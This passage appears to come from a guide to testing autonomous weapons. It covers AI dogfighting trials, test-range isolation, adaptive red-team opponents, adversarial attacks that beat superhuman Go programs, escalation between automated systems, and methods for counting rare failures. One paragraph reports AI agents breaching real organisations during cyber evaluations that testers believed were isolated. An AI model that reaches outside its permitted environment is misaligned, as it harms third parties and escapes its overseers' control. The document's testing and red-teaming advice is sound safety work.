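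In earlier rounds of the trials, Heron's agents also dropped below the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. The simulation included that minimum, so the team could see the failure and work on it. In the last fight, Banger flew low to try to provoke the same mistake, but the agent stayed above the limit. The simulation omitted the 500-foot rule, so the team had no similar prompt to correct the agents' behaviour. Although an independent laboratory had built the simulation, the agents trained in it as well as competing in it, so an omission affected both the training and the contest.

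#### What had to change for flight

DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI agents into the X-62A, a two-seat aircraft that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies with safety pilots aboard. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents in the simulated fights had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

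DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team then had to train and test the agents on staying within the aircraft's physical limits, avoiding collisions with the ground or other aircraft, obeying combat training rules, respecting the zones in which weapons could be used, and keeping a clear line of fire. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

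In the first ACE flights, the live jet fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It does not describe or quantify them, so outsiders can't use this case to estimate how much simulated and live results differ.

The original plan included flights on smaller uncrewed aircraft between the simulator and the full-size jet. DARPA skipped that stage and says this saved a year or more. Skipping it was easier to justify because the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently of its software. The developer of an uncrewed weapon would have less reason to skip the small aircraft.

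In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is four times the minimum distance that the simulated aircraft had failed to keep, though at this speed a jet covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

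Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won. They said the flights were meant to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The flights support that claim for these agents when trained pilots are ready to intervene, but there is no public score to compare with the 5–0 result in the simulator.

#### News since 2024

The flights continued in 2024. In May, the secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

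*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not integrate real sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Another DARPA programme, AIR, plans to study combat between several aircraft in which each agent has only partial information.

In April 2026 the X-62A flew with an infrared sensor that tracked a live T-38 training jet. An agent used the sensor's data to steer the aircraft into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights and describes them as a move from simulated to live target data. The company makes both the sensor and the agent, and its announcement does not give the number of failed attempts. Intercepting one aircraft is also much simpler than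 dogfighting. Even so, nearly six years after the 2020 trials, the tests addressed the most obvious gap between that simulation and a real aircraft.

*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that the Test Pilot School also tested stronger safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its users. A new radar is due next. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the Air Force has begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with other F-16s modified for AI control.

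### Isolating the test range

Isolation means that nothing in a test can affect people, weapons or networks outside it. An all-simulated run is fairly easy to isolate by using a computer with no outside connection. A mixed test at the air base is harder to isolate because it uses equipment that normally shoots and shares data.

If the launcher holds live interceptors, a command meant for a simulated drone could fire one. The team should therefore remove the interceptors or physically disconnect the firing circuit, and not rely on a software setting. The base-defence system also normally exchanges tracks with the second battery, so a computer-generated raid could appear on the screen of a crew unaware of the test. To prevent this, engineers can disconnect the link or connect it to a simulated battery. They should also mark every artificial track, in case one still reaches another crew.

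Real objects can also enter the test. If a lost private plane flies over the range, the crew may mistake it for one of the simulated airliners. Someone outside the exercise should watch the real sky and be able to stop the test with a switch that the software under test does not control, much as the X-62A's safety pilots could.

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations that testers wrongly believed were isolated. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed the breaches in July, and that they happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents from another company, OpenAI, had broken into the AI firm Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. About 700 of some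 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. These systems were not weapons, but the same lessons apply to a weapons range. Testers should try to send a harmless message out of the test environment before each series of runs, have someone outside the test monitor its connections, and stop the test if anything crosses the boundary. They should also assume that an agent that can reach a real target will treat it like a simulated one.

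## Giving the system an opponent that adapts

Once the simulated battle runs, someone has to decide how red behaves in it. The easiest option is a script in which, for example, 12 drones take off at 21:00, fly straight at the fence and keep coming until they hit something or the system shoots them all down.

Engineers then adjust the weapon until it beats this raid. They might turn the launcher to face the direction the drones always come from, or shorten a check that never matters in the script. Each change raises the score, but the score increasingly measures how well the weapon fits the script.

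Random variation only partly solves this. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) evaluates a learned defence against randomised attacks by drones of different speeds, sizes and explosive power. In every attack, though, the drones start within five metres of the same edge of a 200-metre square, so running more attacks won't show testers what happens when drones come from behind.

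### Measuring how far a fixed enemy flatters

Game theory offers a way to measure the problem. Suppose the air base can use one of two firing policies and red can mount one of two attacks. The numbers below are illustrative, and each is the chance that the base is defended with no wrongful engagement.

| Firing policy | Massed raid | A few drones hard to tell from friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
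| Engage early | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Confirm first | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Engaging early works against a massed raid because the defender has no time to check every drone. Against a few ambiguous drones, it leads the defender to shoot at friendly aircraft. A tester who simulates only the massed raid would report a 0.9 chance of success for engaging early and recommend it over confirming first. Once red learns of the choice, it will send the ambiguous drones, and the chance of success will fall to 0.3.

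Blue can do better by choosing at random each night, so that red can't know which policy it will face. Let p be the share of nights on which the system engages early. The base's chances are then:

- Against the massed raid: 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p
- Against the ambiguous drones: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

Red will pick whichever attack gives blue the lower chance. As p grows, blue's chance rises against the massed raid and falls against the ambiguous drones, so the chance blue can guarantee is highest where the two are equal. They are equal when 0.9p = 0.3, so blue should engage early one time in three. Its chance is then about 0.63 whatever red does. Red can limit blue to the same chance by sending the massed raid five times in nine, so no other mix guarantees blue more.

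A strategy's exploitability is this best guaranteed result minus the strategy's score against its best-informed opponent. It is 0.63 − 0.3, or about 0.33, for always engaging early and about 0.13 for always confirming first. Testing against the massed raid alone therefore favours the more exploitable policy, giving it a score of 0.9, three times what it would score against an informed attacker.

A commander may not want to choose at random whether to apply a rule that protects airliners. If she wants one fixed policy, confirming first guarantees 0.5, while engaging early guarantees only 0.3. The calculation also treats a burning fuel store and a shot at an airliner as equally bad, so the team still has to check the separate limits on each.

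Real systems have far too many possible policies for a complete table. Even the board game Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, and nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that a trained attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack shows that the system is at least that exploitable, but a failed one doesn't rule out a better attack.

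### Where the opponent comes from

| Source of red's behaviour | Cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts from doctrine | Low | Failures against known tactics | Tactics the enemy has not used or written down |
| Human red team | High per game, since people play in real time | Tricks that depend on context or on misleading the crew | Weaknesses that take thousands of attempts to find |
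| Search | No training, but heavy computing during every game | Good replies to the situation at hand | Plans that pay off beyond the point where the search stops |
| Learning against the frozen system | One training run per attacker and per software version | A habit of this version that red can exploit | Other habits, and faults in the next version |
| Self-play | One long training run | Strong general tactics | Odd strategies that neither side happens to try |
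| Growing a population of strategies | Many training runs | Several attacks, and a defence that balances them | Attacks that training fails to discover |

Most computer opponents in combat simulations follow scripts, according to *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a US Marine officer's dissertation (Black, 2024). Scripts are still useful because they repeat exactly. If the same raid gets through after a software update but not before it, the update is the likely cause.

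A program can also learn when to use short scripts, such as "take cover", without learning each movement within them. Goodman and colleagues report that this speeds up learning by orders of magnitude but makes the opponent less flexible. Black reports better performance from a similar mixture, in which a learned program makes the high-level decisions and scripts carry them out. His more ambitious design, a hierarchy of learned agents, brought no improvement in initial tests. A team that adopts a learned opponent should therefore check that it beats the old script.

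A red team is a group of people assigned to defeat the system. A member might notice that a friendly patrol drone returns every night at 22:10 and send an armed drone along the same route at 22:05. A program would find this attack only if the simulation included the patrol's timetable. The Department of Defense recommends that red teams keep attacking an autonomous system after fielding, when enemies can also observe how it behaves.

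Search programs choose red's next move by trying many possible moves in a copy of the simulation and comparing the results. Goodman and colleagues recommend this approach because it works without training, provided the simulator is fast and easy to copy. Using the weapon's real code in the simulation can make this impractical. If that code runs only in real time, one machine takes nearly three hours to choose a single move by trying 1,000 continuations of ten seconds each.

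Testers can also search for difficult starting situations instead of clever moves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such a method, MADRID, which needs no training and is much faster than learning an attack.

#### Learning against the frozen system

In this method, testers freeze the weapon's software, then use reinforcement learning to train a red agent against it over thousands of raids. At the air base, the team could reward one agent for reaching the fuel store, another for provoking a shot at a friendly aircraft, and a third for emptying the launcher.

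A learned attacker can also expose faults that random failures would not. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents trained by self-play in poker and other small games against an adversary that removes some of their possible actions. The adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a poker variant with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. A test that cuts the air base's link to the second battery at random moments may therefore understate the harm from a jammer who waits for the worst moment.

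#### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. For the air base, the team would need two agents, because attacking with drones and defending with interceptors are different tasks. The two would improve together, so neither would keep training against a weak opponent.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach a strategy that nobody can exploit, but practical versions may not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest opponent cycles endlessly through the three moves. Agents can also settle into a shared style and never try an unusual attack that would defeat it.

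Self-play is expensive too. In rough estimates from 2020, Goodman and colleagues put a single training run of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi this way, at $250,000 or more. They put a comparable effort in the video game StarCraft II at several million dollars, including the development team.

### Growing a population of strategies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep every strategy found so far and train new ones against the best mix of the old ones. *CyGym* (2025), which applies game theory to simulated network defence, sets out the procedure. Starting from one policy on each side, it would recreate the air base's table as follows:

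1. Blue has "engage early" and red has "massed raid". The team simulates the pairing and gets 0.9.
2. The team freezes each side's policy and trains a new opponent against it. Red learns to send a few ambiguous drones, which brings the result down to 0.3. Blue finds nothing better than engaging early.
3. The team adds red's new policy to the table and calculates the equilibrium, a pair of mixes from which neither side gains by changing alone. Red now always sends ambiguous drones.
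4. The team trains both sides again. Blue learns to confirm first, which raises the result to 0.8.
5. With two policies on each side, the equilibrium is the mix worked out above, worth about 0.63.
6. The team repeats the training until neither side finds a policy that does better.

Suppose red discovers a third attack in the next round, in which its drones fly close behind a landing airliner. Engaging early scores 0.2 against it and confirming first scores 0.6. The new attack lowers the chance to about 0.47 against blue's one-in-three mix. When the team recalculates, blue's best mix is to engage early one time in eight, which guarantees 0.55. The earlier guarantee of 0.63 was correct only for the two attacks in the table.

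The stopping rule has the same weakness. If training finds no better attack, there may be none, or the training may have been too short. In each round, the team also has to train new policies on both sides and simulate every new pairing. With 20 policies on each side, the table has 400 cells. In CyGym's network game, one move can involve any subset of the devices. This makes ordinary reinforcement learning difficult, so the procedure uses a guided search to find each new policy.

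Researchers are adapting the method to military problems. *UC-PSRO* (2026) applies a version to opposing swarms and includes lost communications in the training.

There is some evidence that populations help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter in which researchers froze each trained policy and then trained a fresh opponent against it. Policies from PSRO and from league training, another population method, were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. None of the methods reliably produced a policy that resisted exploitation, and the fresh opponent beat one of the two-player policies more than 90 per cent of the time. PSRO is therefore probably most useful to testers for finding varied attacks.

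### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence on how strong systems handle adaptive attackers comes from Go. Earlier researchers had trained adversarial policies, which are strategies designed to make an opponent play badly, against agents controlling simulated humanoid robots. Those agents performed below human level, so they may have been too weak to resist. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

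The adversary played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It had no access to KataGo's internal numbers, but it could query KataGo for its move in any position and use the answers to plan ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent of the computing that went into training KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This exploit depended on the details of those rules, so the researchers blocked it by preventing KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

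Repeating the training against the defended program produced a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. It won 97.3 per cent of games against the undefended KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

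The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. A weapon that failed in the same way would report full confidence in the label "hostile" while it fired on a friendly aircraft, so an operator couldn't rely on the confidence figure as a warning.

#### Attempts to defend the programs

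After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the old adversary stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly: KataGo's own continued training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

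| Defence | Against the known attack | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding early passes | Attacker won 0% | Attacker won 95.7% at 4,096 positions per move |
| Training on ring positions | Attacker won 0 of 50 games | Attacker won 65% at 4,096 against the December 2023 version, and 56% at 65,536 against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker won a few per cent | Attackers won 81% at 512 and 42% at 65,536 |
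| Different type of neural network | Attacker won 2.5% | Attacker won 78% at 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary won 81 per cent of games when the program it attacked searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096. However, 512 positions is already enough for superhuman play, and the adversary had used less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into the program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players find easy to defend against.

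Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest developing faster ways to generate varied attacks, and name PSRO among the methods that might help. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the transformer program had it too and a program that plays only against its equal may never explore the positions that expose it.

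### What carries over to weapons

KataGo had a high average score and still lost to a weak opponent with the right trick, and there is no obvious reason why a high score would protect a weapon either. The base-defence system could stop 95 of every 100 drones flown by skilled pilots and still fail against an odd formation that no skilled pilot would fly.

If engineers fix a fault and replay the raid that exposed it, a pass shows only that the weapon resists that raid. They should also train a new attacker against the repaired software, and replay the old raids to check that earlier faults have not returned.

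An enemy would find such an attack harder to develop than the Go researchers did. The researchers had a copy of KataGo and could play as many games as they liked, but an enemy at the fence loses drones with every attempt and shows the defenders each new tactic. Wind also pushes drones off course, so the enemy can't position them as precisely as a player places Go stones.

These protections are incomplete. An enemy may capture a launcher, steal the software or buy the same model from an exporter. Without further training, the ring adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One member of Wang's team, an expert player, learned the ring attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot with it in more than 90 per cent of games, without a computer's help. An enemy might therefore practise on its own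 defence system and teach drone pilots the attacks that work.

A weapon is also open to more kinds of attack than a Go program. Go players see the whole board and choose from a limited set of legal moves, while red can jam a radar, copy a transponder or wait for fog. The weapon may be safer in one respect, because an operator can intervene. Even amateurs can see the danger to KataGo's ring, and an operator might see a comparable danger if she has enough time and her own camera view.

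A learned attack may also depend on an error in the simulator, so the team should replay it in a more detailed simulation before changing the weapon.

### Gamebreaker and Mindgame

In 2020, DARPA launched Gamebreaker, a programme to build AI that finds and exploits imbalances in strategy games. *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save*, a Nextgov column from that year, reports that nine teams each chose two commercial games. Each team was to program an AI to break the first game, then see whether the same AI could break the second unmodified. The programme's manager, Daniel Javorsek, hoped to apply the algorithms to the wargames that train US troops.

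The columnist, John Breeden, doubted that this could work. He argued that commercial games rarely have exploitable flaws, that players soon find any that exist, and that people learn to counter every trick. The Go results count against his claim that players soon find flaws. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody before them had exploited its weaknesses. Breeden's doubt about a single AI that breaks every game is more convincing, since the ring attack worked much less well on other Go programs until someone adapted it.

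On 14 October 2026 Marine Corps University announced the Mindgame tournament, in which people will play against an AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the company Strategy Robot developed the AI, which uses computational game theory and adjusts its strategy during a game. Play is due to run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

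The tournament has two scenarios, one between carrier strike groups and one with a drone swarm. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026), players must complete at least five games in each, and the organisers will average each player's five highest scores.

This scoring rewards players who find a weakness in the AI and use it repeatedly, so the tournament could also test how exploitable the AI is. The organisers would need to publish every game in the order they were played. If players lose their first few games and then win steadily, they have probably learned the AI's habits. The final standings alone can't show this, because a player with five wins in six games and one with five wins in 50 could get the same score.

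### Two autonomous systems facing each other

So far red has been trying to win. But when both sides use autonomous systems that react to each other, the exchange can escalate even though neither side wants a fight.

Suppose the neighbouring state also has an automated defence, which treats any interceptor that crosses the border as an attack and responds by sending two drones at the launcher. Blue's system fires one interceptor at each drone, and on average 75% of these interceptors cross the border. Each crossing then leads to an average of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 further crossings. These numbers are illustrative.

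If a single stray interceptor starts the exchange, the neighbour sends 2 drones, then 3, then about 4 or 5, then about 7. By the fourth round, blue has fired all 16 interceptors and has none left for any drones that follow. If an average of only 0.4 interceptors per drone crossed the border, each crossing would lead to an average of 0.8 more, and the exchange would usually die out. The outcome depends on the number of drones the neighbour sends per crossing multiplied by the number of interceptors that cross per drone, and each side's engineers know only their own number.

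Some writers call such an exchange a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and the main US share indices fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes before recovering almost as fast. They argue that automated weapons could similarly turn a small error into a battle before anyone understood what was happening.

The comparison supports the claim that programs can together produce a result no designer intended, but it is weaker on speed and scale. Trading programs can act thousands of times a second, whereas drones take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of missiles. The comparison also understates the danger of war, because two hostile states have no exchange to call a halt and nobody can cancel a missile strike. During the crash, an automatic safeguard halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds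 and prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

One objection to simulating such an encounter is that blue doesn't have the enemy's software. Connecting two copies of blue's own system would show only how it reacts to itself. An opponent trained to win is also a poor substitute, because the neighbour in this example loses from the exchange as well. The Department of Defense warns that assumptions about an adversary's behaviour may not match real threats. Whether anyone can validate a model of an enemy is a separate question.

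The team can still vary what it doesn't know by running the encounter with neighbours that send an average of 0.5, one, two or five drones each time an interceptor crosses the border, and that react after a second or a minute. If an average of 0.4 interceptors cross for each drone sent, the exchange stays under control as long as the neighbour sends fewer than 2.5 drones per crossing. Intelligence officers can probably judge whether the real number is more likely to be one or ten, even if they don't know it exactly.

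Blue can also build in its own halt, such as a rule that the system stops after four launches in a minute until the operator approves more. The team would have to test this rule against an adaptive attacker too, because red could send four cheap decoys to trigger the pause and time the armed drones to arrive while the operator is still deciding.

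## Finding rare failures and counting runs

Many wrongful shots can happen without an attacker trained to defeat the weapon. A friendly drone might come home in fog with a dead transponder just as the second battery relays a bad track. If such a combination comes up once in 10,000 encounters, the team has to decide which battles to simulate to find it, and work out how many battles without a wrongful shot would show that such shots are rare enough.

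### Spreading the runs out

Suppose ten factors could matter at the air base, such as the drone's speed and height, the visibility, and the delay in transponder replies. Testing every combination of five values for each factor would take nearly 10 million runs.

In a factorial design, testers run every combination of a few chosen values. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 runs. A well-chosen eighth of these, called a fractional factorial design, is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors. But the two values are usually a low one and a high one, and software with many thresholds may fail only in between. For example, it might fire on silent drones at 40 metres per second, the attackers' cruising speed, but not at 20 or 60.

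Space-filling designs also cover the middle of each factor's range. In Latin hypercube sampling, testers with 1,000 runs cut each factor's range into 1,000 slices, use every slice once, and combine the slices at random. Each factor then takes 1,000 different values instead of two. Random combinations can still leave gaps, so a maximin design uses the arrangement whose two closest runs are as far apart as possible. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) reviews both approaches.

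Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2021) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation, write in *Space Filling Designs for Modeling & Simulation Validation* that space-filling designs are often the most effective and efficient way to collect data from a simulation. But defence testers use them much less for simulations than they use classical designs for live tests, according to IDA's *Test Design Challenges in Defense Testing*.

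Even well-spread runs can miss a failure that needs several conditions at once. If three factors must each lie in a particular tenth of their range, the failing combinations fill a thousandth of the space, and 1,000 random runs have about a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. With four such factors, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

When runs are spread across a range of conditions, the share that fail does not measure how often the weapon would fail in use. The team might do as many runs in dense fog as in clear air, although the base has fog on only three nights a year.

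### Surrogate models and boundary search

The team can get more from its runs by using early results to choose later ones. A surrogate model is a simple program that predicts the full simulation's output from the runs so far. One common type, a Gaussian process, also gives a margin of uncertainty, which is wide where the team has done few runs.

Suppose the decision software gives each track a hostility score from 0 to 1 and fires above 0.9. The team should model the score instead of the launches, because a friendly drone that scores 0.88 is a warning even though nothing was fired. The search then works like this:

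1. Run 200 encounters from a space-filling design and record the scores.
2. Fit the surrogate to them.
3. Use it to find encounters where the predicted score is close to 0.9 or very uncertain.
4. Run those in the full simulation, refit the surrogate and repeat.

This is a form of boundary search, which looks for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. For example, silent friendly drones might score 0.2 at speeds up to 35 metres per second and 0.95 at 38. The Department of Defense recommends such regions for live tests. The team would learn more from a flight at 36 metres per second than from one at 20, because near the boundary a small error in the simulation could reverse the result.

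Outlier search looks for single results that don't fit the pattern, such as one launch at a drone flying at 15 metres per second. The cause may be a fault in the weapon or in the simulation, and engineers can replay the run to find out which.

If no early run lands in a narrow failing region, the surrogate may smooth over it and confidently predict that the region is safe. Adding factors makes this more likely. The department suggests splitting the space into parts or running more simulations, and checking that the surrogate doesn't fit its own data too closely. Fitting the surrogate evenly across the whole space also wastes runs because, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out, most of the computationally intensive runs then probably fall outside the failure region.

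### Adaptive stress testing

The methods above set the conditions at the start of a run, but many failures depend on a sequence of events during it, such as a missed radar detection, then a gust, then a late transponder reply. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search for such sequences as a learning problem. A program chooses the disturbances step by step and tries to cause a failure. Unlike the trained attackers described earlier, it also searches for the most likely sequence that leads to one.

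It needs a model of how probable each disturbance is. The program receives three kinds of reward:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points according to how far the run was from a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable. Suppose the air base's software fires on a friendly drone after three missed replies, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after one huge radar error with a probability of 1 in a billion. The missed replies lower the total by 6.9 points and the radar error lowers it by 20.7, so the program selects the missed replies. The penalty for distance helps before any run has failed, because it identifies the runs that came closest to failing.

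Lee and colleagues used a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program controls only the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. It builds a tree of seed sequences as follows:

1. Start the encounter from the beginning.
2. At each point already in the tree, either try a new random seed or reuse an old one. When reusing, pick the seed with the highest average reward plus a bonus for seeds tried less often.
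3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the run's total reward to update the averages along its path.
5. Save the run if it is the best so far, then start again.

The program works without access to the internals of the weapon's software, so testers can use it on code that a developer refuses to disclose. They can also replay any failure by entering the same seeds. This doesn't work if the software's response times vary from run to run, so the team should first check that the same seeds produce the same battle.

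#### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search started from 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a failure in 18. Random simulation found none with the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters.

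In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system gave all three pilots the same climb rate to follow, so the aircraft drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X's developers already knew of this fault, so finding it was a useful check that the search detects real problems. Two batteries that exchange tracks could have similar faults.

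Other failures occurred only when pilots flew in ways they almost never do, such as accelerating towards another aircraft at the last moment. The simulator left out the early warnings that make such blunders rarer, so these failures were even less likely than the simulator's model suggested. Identifying the "most likely" failure therefore depends on the team supplying accurate probabilities.

The same method can compare two systems by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. Across 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 failures by ACAS X that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided, and 39 failures by TCAS that ACAS X avoided. After a software update, the air base's team could use this method to look for cases where the new version fires on a friendly drone and the old one doesn't.

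#### Trucks and ships

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cut in front of the simulated truck while the search added errors to the car's perceived position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. After training, the search caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents each.

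However, its failures tended to follow a single pattern. A second method repeatedly kept the most dangerous 30 per cent of its runs and trained a diffusion model, a type of model used to generate images, to produce more like them. It caused collisions in only about 3 per cent of 300 runs, but the collisions were more varied and needed more likely errors. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time, and the other five were the planner's fault. Testers should sort failures this way before they ask engineers to fix the software.

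Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a search program to steer two ships into the path of a third that was trying to avoid collisions. It succeeded in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the third ship's software so that it turned left instead of right to avoid a collision, the number of successes fell to 19. After they trained the search program on both versions, the number rose to 55.

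If they had stopped at 19, the new software would have looked much safer than it was. A search therefore needs retraining after an update, just as a trained attacker does. This can be slow, since training runs for the ships typically took more than five days.

### What a clean record proves

As with trained attackers, a search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none. To calculate how high the failure rate could still be when no run has failed, the team needs runs drawn at random from the encounters the weapon will face.

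Let p be the chance of a wrongful launch in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the air base's limit of 1 wrongful launch in 10,000 encounters, 3/n has to be 1/10,000, so the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful launch. A system exactly at the limit would still pass this test one time in 20.

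One machine running at fifty times real speed takes 100 hours to simulate 30,000 encounters, with one encounter per ten-minute run. The team needs 30,000 encounters for each kind of aircraft, because the limit applies to each kind separately.

A good system can also fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, there is a 26% chance of at least one wrongful launch in 30,000 encounters. With one wrongful launch, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team would need about 47,000 encounters to meet the limit. The team should decide beforehand how many runs to do and how many wrongful launches to allow, because if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, it no longer has a 95% bound. If engineers change the software after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

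Measuring a rate takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of 10^−r with an error of 10 per cent takes about 10^(r+2) random runs. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about a million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

#### Why similar runs count for less

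The rule of three assumes independent encounters. Suppose the team reaches 30,000 encounters by simulating 300 flights 100 times each, with different radar noise every time. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the drone's route, the team has effectively tested only 300 independent encounters, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The noise usually matters somewhat. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs count as about 2,750 independent runs, and the bound is about 1 in 900.

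If no run has failed, the team can use the hostility scores instead of failures to estimate the correlation. If 100 repeats of a flight all score between 0.41 and 0.43 while different flights range from 0.1 to 0.8, the repeats add very little information. Results for several airliners in one simulated raid are also correlated, because the airliners share the same weather and attack.

### Importance sampling

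Random runs are wasteful when nearly all the risk comes from a small share of encounters. In the earlier illustrative case, the hard encounters are those with friendly drones whose transponders are dead. They make up 1 per cent of all encounters, and the software fires on 1 per cent of these drones but never wrongly on anything else. The overall rate of wrongful firing is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 encounters.

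In 1,000 random encounters, the team can expect only 0.1 wrongful launches and has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. In 1,000 encounters of the hard type, it can expect 10. It then multiplies the rate it finds, 10 in 1,000, by the hard type's 1 per cent share of real encounters and gets 1 in 10,000 again. To estimate the rate with an error of 10 per cent, it needs 10,000 hard runs instead of a million random ones.

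In importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then weights each failure by the case's real probability divided by its probability in the test.

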